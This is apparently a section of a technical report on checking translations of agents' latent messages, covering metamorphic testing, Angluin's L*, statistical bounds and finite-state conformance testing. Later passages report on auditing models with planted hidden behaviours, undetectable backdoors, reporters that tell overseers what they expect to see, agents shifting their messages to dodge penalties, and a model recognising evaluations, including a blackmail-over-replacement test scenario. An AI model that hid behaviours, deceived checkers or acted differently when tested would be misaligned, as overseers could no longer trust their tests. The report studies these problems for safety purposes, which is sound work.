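The first two rules test whether the receiver understands and uses the sentence. "A person is in aisle 3" would pass both as easily as "aisle 3 is blocked", so these rules can't show which translation is right. They are still worth applying, because if negating the sentence doesn't change what the receiver does, agreement in that context is no evidence for the translation. The last two rules test the translation itself, and a computer can apply them to thousands of simulated scenes.

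Rules like these produce many violations, many of them false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the largest study to test such rules on language models, collected 191 rules from earlier research and applied 36 of them to three models in 561,267 tests. The models violated the rules in 18 per cent of the tests on average. In one case, GPT-4 changed its answer about whether one sentence followed from another when the researchers paraphrased the input.

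Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60 per cent were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from none to 70 per cent, depending on the rule and the task. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that a paraphrase can change the meaning by accident, and that two different answers can both be acceptable. Somebody therefore has to check a violation before treating it as a counterexample to a translation.

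### Repairing a translation, and Angluin's algorithm

Once the engineers have a counterexample, they can repair the translation and search again. The model for this loop is the L\* algorithm from *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987). A learner has to identify an unknown set of strings, given that some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. The learner can ask a teacher whether a particular string belongs to the set (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is right about every string (an equivalence query). If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a string that it gets wrong.

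The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* use as an example the set of strings made up of the letters *a* and *b* in which the number of *b*s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

1. The learner starts with a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The teacher replies with the counterexample *bbb*.
2. Using membership queries, the learner finds the point in *bbb* at which the automaton goes wrong, and adds a state there. The new automaton still rejects everything, so the teacher gives *bbb* again.
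3. The learner adds a third state. Further membership queries show that it needs a fourth.
4. The four-state automaton counts *b*s correctly, and the teacher confirms that it is right.

The learner classified infinitely many strings correctly with three equivalence queries and a single counterexample, which it used twice. Each counterexample leads the learner to distinguish two situations it had treated as the same, so the number of equivalence queries can't exceed the number of states in the smallest correct automaton.

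For a translation, a membership query corresponds to running the agents in one chosen situation, which the engineers can do. An equivalence query would mean asking whether the translation is right throughout the range, which nobody can answer. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, shows that random tests can replace equivalence queries if the learner accepts a result that is probably approximately correct for situations drawn the same way as the tests.

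The engineers can't rely on membership queries alone. If an agent reacts to one exact combination of 20 yes/no features, finding it can take $2^{20} - 1$ queries, which is over a million. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no algorithm can efficiently learn automata from counterexamples alone either, because an unhelpful teacher can always choose ones that rule out very few possibilities.

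If the list of rival translations is finite, one can use Angluin's majority-vote strategy, which proposes, for each situation, the response that most of the remaining rivals predict. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of them. If common-sense restrictions leave about 41 of the 4,096 rules, five counterexamples are enough to leave only one. But the proposed responses, taken together, may not correspond to any sentence that a person could read.

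### A translation that gains conditions

Suppose the patrol robot has another vector, $v$, which the translator renders as "aisle 5 is closed". In testing, every delivery robot was carrying a load, and every one detoured whether it received $v$ or the sentence. The engineers search for a counterexample.

| Translation | Counterexample found | After $v$ | After the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aisle 5 is closed" | a robot with no load | drives through | detours |
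| "Aisle 5 is closed to loaded robots" | a loaded robot in slow mode | drives through | detours |
| "Aisle 5 is closed to loaded robots, except in slow mode" | a loaded robot in slow mode with worn tyres | detours | drives through |

After each counterexample, the engineers must find which feature caused the disagreement. Suppose the robot with no load also differed from a robot that had passed the test in seven other ways, including its battery level, its direction and the time of day. The engineers can start from the case that passed and change four of the eight features to match the counterexample. If the disagreement appears, they look for the cause among those four, and otherwise among the rest. Halving the group each time takes three tests to find one feature that matters, given the values of the others. L\* uses the same method to find where in a string the disagreement arises.

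The engineers could repair the third translation by adding "unless its tyres are worn". But the conditions suggest a simpler sentence, "the floor of aisle 5 is slippery", which would explain why load, speed and tyres all matter. It also leads to new predictions, for example that the patrol robot will send $v$ after someone mops the floor. If these predictions hold, and the receiver acts the same after this sentence as after $v$ in all the earlier cases, then the simpler sentence is a much better translation than the list of exceptions.

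### Repairs that only memorise

A bad repair only adds an exception for each counterexample. In the example with *a*s and *b*s, a learner could reject every string except *bbb*. The next counterexample might be *abbb*, then *babb*, and the learner would have to keep adding exceptions forever.

The same can happen to a translation. Suppose it is wrong in 10,000 of a million situations, and the engineers find 50 of them and add an exception for each. The translation now passes all 50 tests but is still wrong in 9,950 situations. A random search would take about 100 tests on average to find an error, both before and after the repairs.

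Only a new search can show whether a repair has generalised. The engineers should keep the old counterexamples to check that later repairs don't undo earlier ones, but they can't use them to measure progress. The new search should use new situations and preferably another method, since a translator can also learn to avoid errors on the kinds of case that one method tends to produce. If the engineers then use the new counterexamples to repair the translation, they need another search.

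Odd exceptions in a translation are sometimes correct. In the work on balanced brackets, the extracted automata were slightly wrong about brackets because the network had learned accidental patterns in its training data. A tidier automaton would have described the intended language better but the network worse. Trying a few small variations on each counterexample can show whether it belongs to a wider pattern or is an isolated quirk.

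When a translation fails, it may also be unclear what needs repair. The translator may be at fault, or the receiver may have misread a correct sentence. In ordinary software, a failing test usually leads to a particular piece of code, but *From Untestable to Testable* notes that a language model's fault may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

### Calibrating a search with planted errors

A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found an error. The engineers can estimate this by planting some:

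1. Take translations that have survived careful checking, and make each one wrong in a known way, for example by removing a condition.
2. Mix them with unaltered translations, and run the search with its usual budget. Whoever runs it should not know which translations are wrong.
3. Count how many planted errors the search finds, and how often it reports a counterexample to an unaltered translation.

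If the search finds 40 of 50 planted errors, we can estimate that it detects about 80 per cent of errors of that kind, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. The result gives little information about other kinds of error. A search that is good at finding missing conditions may rarely detect that "aisle 3 is blocked" should be "aisle 3 will soon be blocked".

Detection rates vary a lot between kinds of planted flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 language models, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent when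 it used the best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts.

How the researchers planted and concealed the behaviours mattered about as much as the tool. The easiest and hardest groups of models had the same 14 behaviours. Success averaged 51.3 per cent across tools for the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It averaged 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing on one type of planted flaw can create false confidence. They add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise more diffusely in training, and the same could be true of planted mistranslations.

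Using different search methods may therefore help more than running one for longer. One tool in the study, Petri, gave the investigator summaries of long test conversations. This slightly lowered the investigator's overall success rate, to 30.9 per cent. But with Petri, the investigator identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary conversation. For models that secretly prioritised animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with ordinary conversation. Investigators also misinterpreted evidence they already had. When summaries described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, investigators took this for flattery. A search with a numerical threshold avoids such misinterpretation, but only for the responses it measures.

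### What finding nothing supports

Suppose the engineers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a translation is missing a condition. Their search detects 80 per cent of such errors, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a missing condition falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 0.08$$

If the engineers also gave timing errors a 30 per cent chance, but the search detects only 10 per cent of them, the same empty result lowers that chance only to about 28 per cent. The result does not change the probability of an error that the search can't detect at all.

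If the search was random, an empty result also supports a claim about how often the translation fails in situations drawn the same way. A guided search doesn't support such a claim directly, because it visits some situations far more often than they occur. For the same reason, the number of counterexamples it finds is not an error rate. A useful report of an unsuccessful search would state the range of contexts, the threshold, the method, the budget and the detection rate for each kind of planted error.

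*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) explains that someone who trains a model can plant a difference in its behaviour that no efficient search can find by querying the model. This holds under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can feasibly forge a digital signature. Accidental errors are unlikely to be so well hidden, but they can still occur only with a combination of features that nobody tries.

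In such cases, engineers may not need to search for the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that briefly training a model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a planted behaviour without anyone knowing what triggers it. This has worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with other methods. The training also changes the model, so engineers who used it on the patrol robot would still have to reproduce in the original robot any behaviour they found before counting it against a translation.

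## Under what assumptions could a finite number of tests be enough?

Even a long search can miss an error that depends on features nobody tried. Engineers can draw conclusions about untested situations only if they assume something that connects those situations to the tested ones. They might assume that future situations resemble the tested ones, that the agent has a limited memory, or that only a limited set of translations is plausible. For each assumption, there is a mathematical result about how much testing is enough.

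### Future situations come from the same source

Suppose the engineers draw 3,000 situations at random from the warehouse's daily work, and the translation passes in every one. If it fails in a share $p$ of situations, the chance that $n$ independent tests find no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 tests, $p$ is about 0.1 per cent. A translation that failed more often would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score, so the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. (This is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is that low, which also depends on how likely errors were to begin with.)

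An error rate of 0.1 per cent still allows about 1,000 errors in a million messages. To bring the limit down to one error in a million, the engineers would need about three million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 situations come from 30 days, and the translation fails only on certain days, such as when a lorry arrives, the engineers have only 30 independent tests. The upper limit on the share of days when it fails is then nearly 10 per cent.

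The engineers must also settle on the translation before they run the tests. Suppose a program tries 100 translations that each fail in 0.1 per cent of situations. About five of them will pass all 3,000 tests by luck, and the program will report one of those. With $K$ candidates, the limit rises to

$$p \approx \frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{n}$$

For 4,096 candidates and 3,000 tests, that is 0.38 per cent. The result changes slowly as the number of candidates grows, because only the logarithm of that number enters the formula.

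A change in the warehouse is a much bigger problem. Suppose the translation fails only when there is a pallet in the aisle, which happens in one situation in 10,000. The 3,000 tests then have a 74 per cent chance of including no pallet. If the warehouse later starts storing goods on pallets, and one situation in ten has a pallet in the aisle, the error rate rises to 10 per cent, a hundred times the limit. The belief-matching score had the same weakness.

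The engineers can keep part of the guarantee if they can set a limit on how much more common any situation will become. If no situation becomes more than 20 times as common as it was in testing, the error rate can't be more than 20 times as high, so 0.1 per cent becomes at most 2 per cent. But the pallets became 1,000 times as common, and there is no such limit for a situation that never arose before. Setting a limit requires knowledge of the future warehouse, which the tests don't provide.

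### The agent has a limited number of states

An agent's message can depend on earlier events as well as on what it sees now, so testing it once on every scene may not be enough. Engineers can describe such an agent as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of internal states. Each input makes the machine produce an output and move to its next state, and the current state is its only record of the past.

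Suppose the translation of $z$ is "aisle 3 has just become blocked". The patrol robot should send $z$ when it first finds the aisle blocked, and not again until the aisle has been clear in between. A machine with two states is enough for this:

| State | If the aisle is blocked | If the aisle is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | send $z$ and move to "reported" | send nothing and stay |
| Reported | send nothing and stay | send nothing and move to "ready" |

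Assume that the real robot has at most two states, always responds the same way to the same input in the same state, and returns to its starting state when the engineers reset it. Three tests, with a reset before each, then settle how it responds to every sequence of blocked and clear aisles, however long:

| Scenes shown | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| clear, blocked | nothing, $z$ |
| blocked, blocked, blocked | $z$, nothing, nothing |
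| blocked, clear, blocked | $z$, nothing, $z$ |

In the second test, the robot responds differently to the first and second blocked scenes, so it must be in a different state after sending $z$. These two states are the only ones it has. The other steps show which state each input leads to, because the robot's response to a final blocked scene distinguishes the two.

Now suppose the robot has a third state and uses it to repeat $z$ as a reminder at every third look while the aisle stays blocked. The robot passes all three tests, but it sends $z$ again at the fourth blocked scene, when "aisle 3 has just become blocked" is false.

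Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests can rule out every such robot. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that if the longest test has $N$ inputs, a machine can behave correctly for the first $N$ inputs and incorrectly after that. Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any set of experiments on it, some different machine would have given the same results. *Bell’s Theorem from Moore’s Theorem* (Fields, 2012) points out that observations can therefore set a lower limit on a machine's number of states, but never an upper limit.

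With a limit, the problem has a solution. As Lee and Yannakakis recount in *Conformance Testing*, Moore also posed the problem of checking an unknown machine against a known design, and asked for a better method than his own. Vasilevskii later proved that the necessary length of the test grows only polynomially with the size of the machine, and Chow found an efficient way to construct the test for machines with a reliable reset. The method behind the three tests above works as follows:

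1. For each state in the design, find a sequence of inputs that leads to it.
2. After each of these sequences, try every possible sequence of $e + 1$ further inputs, where $e$ is the number of extra states that the real machine might have.
3. After each of those, apply inputs that reveal which state the machine is in.

Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give the number of tests, up to a constant factor, as

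$$n^2\, p^{\,e+1}$$

where $n$ is now the number of states in the design and $p$ the number of different inputs. The table shows the exact number of tests for the two-state robot, and the value of the formula for a robot with ten states and eight inputs (three yes/no features).

| Extra states allowed | Two states, two inputs | Ten states, eight inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 800 |
| 1 | 6 | 6,400 |
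| 2 | 12 | 51,200 |
| 3 | 24 | 409,600 |
| 10 | 3,072 | 859 billion |

If the engineers allow one extra state, one of the six tests shows the robot four blocked scenes in a row, which exposes the reminder. But each further state multiplies the number of tests by the number of inputs. In the lecture slides *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis explains why with the example of a combination lock, a machine with $n$ states that responds to one particular sequence of $n-1$ inputs and to no other. A tester may have to try every sequence of that length to find the right one. Extra states could form such a lock inside a robot that otherwise behaves correctly.

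The assumption of only a few extra states is also hard to defend. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes/no variable can double a machine's number of states. If the ten-state robot remembers one more fact than the engineers realised, such as whether it is on its way to charge, it may have ten extra states. Allowing for that many could take 859 billion tests, or about 27,000 years at one test a second.

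Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption, that every state of the real machine is within a few inputs of the states that the designers know how to reach. Such a machine can still be large. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, allowing two further inputs covers machines with up to 9,309 states. They proved that Chow's method and several others already find every error in this larger class, though three well-known methods do not. The engineers then only have to assume that the robot's odd behaviour starts soon after something familiar, not that the robot is simple. The tests would still miss odd behaviour that, as in a combination lock, starts only after a long enough sequence of particular inputs.

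Neither version fits neural agents well. By Liu's estimate, one hidden state can hold over 40,000 bits, enough for $2^{40{,}000}$ different states. Most of these may lead to the same behaviour, but Moore's result implies that the engineers can't establish this by watching the robot. They can be more confident of a limit they build in. For example, an agent whose only memory between steps is three bits has at most eight states.

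The other conditions can fail too. Lee and Yannakakis assume that the machine does not change during the tests, which rules out a robot that is still learning. A language model whose output varies by chance violates the condition that the same input in the same state always produces the same response.

The method also does not distinguish between cases that the engineers describe as one input. If "blocked" covers both workers and pallets, even a complete set of tests run only with workers does not show the response to pallets. To avoid this, the engineers have to list the two as separate inputs, so they must already have thought of the distinction.

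Communication makes the task easier in one respect. Larrauri and Bloem study chains in which one machine's outputs are the next machine's inputs, as with a sender and a receiver. The second machine only has to behave correctly on sequences the first can produce, just as a translation only has to be faithful within its stated range. Their method worked on chains with up to a thousand states, but it requires a complete description of the first machine, which nobody has for a neural sender.

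### Only a limited set of translations is plausible

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, wanted to know whether people could ever translate the communication of sperm whales, for which no parallel text exists. Their theory does not use the whales' behaviour either. It starts with a family $\Theta$ of candidate translators and a prior $\rho$, which gives each English text a probability according to how plausible it is as something a whale might say. Given recorded messages $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the method chooses the translator $f_\theta$ whose translations are together the most plausible, by maximising

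$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} \rho\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

A wrong translator may produce sensible sentences for a while, but the more it translates, the harder it becomes to stay consistent. Suppose a translator always turns "reef" into "ocean basin". Eventually its translations will place many sea turtles in the ocean basin, where turtles don't live. The language model GPT-3 assigned a short text with this error about a thousandth of the probability it assigned to the correct version.

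This might help in the warehouse. If the translator renders $z$ as "a person is in aisle 3", and the patrol robot sends $z$ at three in the morning when the building is locked, the prior should count against that translation, but only if it contains information about the warehouse's opening hours.

The theory makes several assumptions:

- The family contains the true translator, which is the one that a "mermaid" fluent in both languages would use.
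- Each translator is one-to-one, so two different messages never get the same translation. (Goldwasser and colleagues also outline an extension to translations that lose information.)
- The prior never gives a true translation a probability of zero.
- The recorded messages are independent draws from the same source as the messages on which errors will count.

The last of these is also the assumption behind the 3,000 tests. Even if all four hold, the error depends on how the language and the prior are related, so Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simple models of that relation.

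In the "common nonsense" model, some texts are impossible both as translations and according to the prior, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts that are nonsense of this kind, chosen at random and at most one half. Let $|T|$ be the number of texts that the language could express before the nonsense is taken out. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most

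$$\frac{6}{\alpha}\,\max\!\left(\frac{1}{m},\, \frac{16}{|T|}\right) \ln\frac{6|\Theta|}{\delta}$$

The formula resembles the one for choosing among $K$ translations after 3,000 tests. Each time a wrong translator makes a mistake, it has a chance $\alpha$ of producing nonsense and giving itself away. More messages mean more chances to catch it, and more candidates mean more chances for one of them to escape. But the guarantee stops improving once the recordings outnumber a sixteenth of $|T|$, because a language with few things to say offers few chances to catch an error. Here are some values for 4,096 candidates, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$:

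| Texts the language can express | Messages recorded | Limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | any number above 62,500 | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | any number | above 100%, so no guarantee |

These values are for a very small family of translators. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a five-billion-parameter neural translator for human languages. If each parameter takes 16 bits, guaranteeing an error rate of 1 per cent would take about 67 trillion messages, from a language that can express 16 times as many texts. Levy and colleagues' agents use a six-symbol code that allows at most 69 billion messages, and the agents seem to use far fewer. Neural networks often learn from much less data than such worst-case formulas require, so a translator might do well on that code. But this theorem doesn't guarantee it, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some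 families of translators no method can improve on the limit by more than a constant factor.

Their other model treats a language as a set of facts that link pairs of things, such as "sharks eat salmon". The translator has to match each of $r$ things that the whales mention to one of $n$ things with English names. Let $d$ be the average number of facts about each thing in English, and let $\alpha$ now stand for how far the two sets of facts agree. With 99 per cent probability, the error rate is at most a constant times

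$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

The second term shrinks as the number of messages grows, but the first does not. If two animals eat the same things and the same things eat them, no number of sentences about eating will show which name belongs to which. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that richer languages should be easier to translate, because each thing takes part in more facts. (They checked this on artificial languages with nine or fewer things to translate, so it is a long way from whales.)

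Agents' messages would therefore be easiest to translate if they were varied, had parts with stable meanings, and concerned things that English speakers also describe. The messages in this report often don't meet these conditions. If a robot only reports whether aisles are blocked, the prior can rule out very few wrong translations. The theory also assumes that the translator maps each message to a sentence without using the receiver's context, but "A B A" in the game with coloured shapes meant different things in different rounds. And if people and obstructions occur in all the same relations, as they did on the tidy floor, swapping the two words doesn't change how plausible the translations are.

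Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a translation's plausibility is only limited evidence of success. They say millions of fluent translations that stayed consistent over time would be encouraging, but they also describe two beings who talk through an erroneous translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Training against the check

So far, we have assumed that the check's result does not affect the translator or the agents. It does when engineers use the check for training, for example by rewarding a translator whenever a human checker approves its sentence. The translator may then learn to produce the sentences the checker expects.

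*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, analyses this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the diamond through cameras. A second model, the reporter, has to translate the AI's internal state into answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases in which they are sure of the answer. A reporter that reads the answer from the AI's internal state will score perfectly on these cases, but so will one that works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two give different answers only when the cameras are misleading, which is when people most need the reporter and can't check its answers.

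The same could happen in the warehouse if the checkers judge each translation by watching a camera that shows half of aisle 3. One translator reports what $z$ conveys, and another reports what the checkers will see. Both pass if everything that blocks the aisle during the tests is in the visible half. Later, when a pallet blocks the hidden half, the second translator reports that the aisle is clear.

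More tests of the same kind don't help, because the checkers make the same mistake each time. If they would approve a false sentence whenever the camera misleads them, 3,000 approvals put an upper limit on how often they would disapprove, but not on how often the translator is wrong. Preferring plausible translations may not help either, since a translator that predicts what people expect to hear will produce very plausible sentences. The Center considered penalising complicated reporters, because honest translation might be simpler than imitating a person. But if the AI's concepts are very different from ours, imitation might be simpler.

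The Center was looking for training methods that would work even in the worst case, and its report does not show that ordinary training usually produces the bad kind of reporter. The argument is also weaker where checkers can discover the truth later in another way, for example by walking down the aisle. It implies that, in at least some of the tests, the checkers should know more than the translator can predict they know.

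Engineers can also use the translator's output to train the agents, for example by penalising the patrol robot whenever its translated messages describe something unacceptable. The robot can then get a higher reward if its conduct changes, or if its conduct stays the same but its messages change so that they translate acceptably. The reward doesn't depend on which of these happens. The second outcome doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever was followed by a higher reward.

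Such training undermines each of the assumptions. The messages no longer come from the source that the engineers sampled, the agent has changed since it was tested, and the family of candidate translators may no longer include one that translates the new code correctly. The same applies to a verbalizer and its reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimisation would probably turn their explanations into a private code eventually, although they have not observed this in their main training runs.

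To preserve the value of a test, engineers can stop training before they run it and keep its results out of any later reward.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Every test then differs from ordinary use in this respect, so zero failures in 3,000 tests would put an upper bound on the error rate in tests but not in ordinary use, even if the scenes were otherwise identical. In a finite-state machine, this recognition could be the one extra yes/no variable that doubles the number of states.

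In a May 2026 paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being evaluated. They took its responses in 16 evaluations, seven testing its conduct and nine its abilities. From each response they chose 50 tokens at random, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one, and used another model to judge whether the description indicated that Opus thought it was in an evaluation. They counted a response as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judging model on 97 per cent of them.

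By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never said in its responses that it suspected a test. Stated awareness exceeded 5 per cent on only one evaluation. In that scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one response, Opus chose not to blackmail him and expressed no suspicion, but a description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

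The researchers cannot check these descriptions against what the model really believed, and the descriptions come from the kind of verbalizer that often makes false claims. They therefore tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was higher on the evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, though several of the differences could be chance. These are counterfactual tests like those the pallet provided, and they make it more likely that the measure tracks something real.

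The percentages themselves mean much less, because the measure is not calibrated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a score of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. They also say that the rule of counting a response if any of 50 descriptions qualifies is arbitrary. The rule is sensitive to false alarms too. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, independently of the rest, nearly 5 per cent of responses would count as aware. In ordinary coding sessions the measure flagged 2 out of 50 (4 per cent), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this as a rough level of noise, but with only 50 sessions the true level could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a score just above 5 per cent is weak evidence.

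The measure can also underestimate awareness. In the blackmail evaluation, it showed less awareness than Opus expressed openly, apparently because 50 random tokens from a long response often missed the passage where the model mentioned its suspicion. Even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not mention the suspicion.

A model may also recognise a test without acting differently because of it. On a well-known set of programming problems, the descriptions sometimes named the test, but this may just mean that the problems have a familiar format. The measurements don't show how Opus would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test. They also concern a model responding to prompts, not agents exchanging latent messages, so we don't know whether a patrol robot would recognise a staged pallet.

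Tests are harder to recognise if engineers make them realistic and draw some of the cases from the robots' ordinary work. Comparing staged scenes with real ones helps engineers detect disturbances, and it also gives some indication of whether test results carry over to ordinary use.
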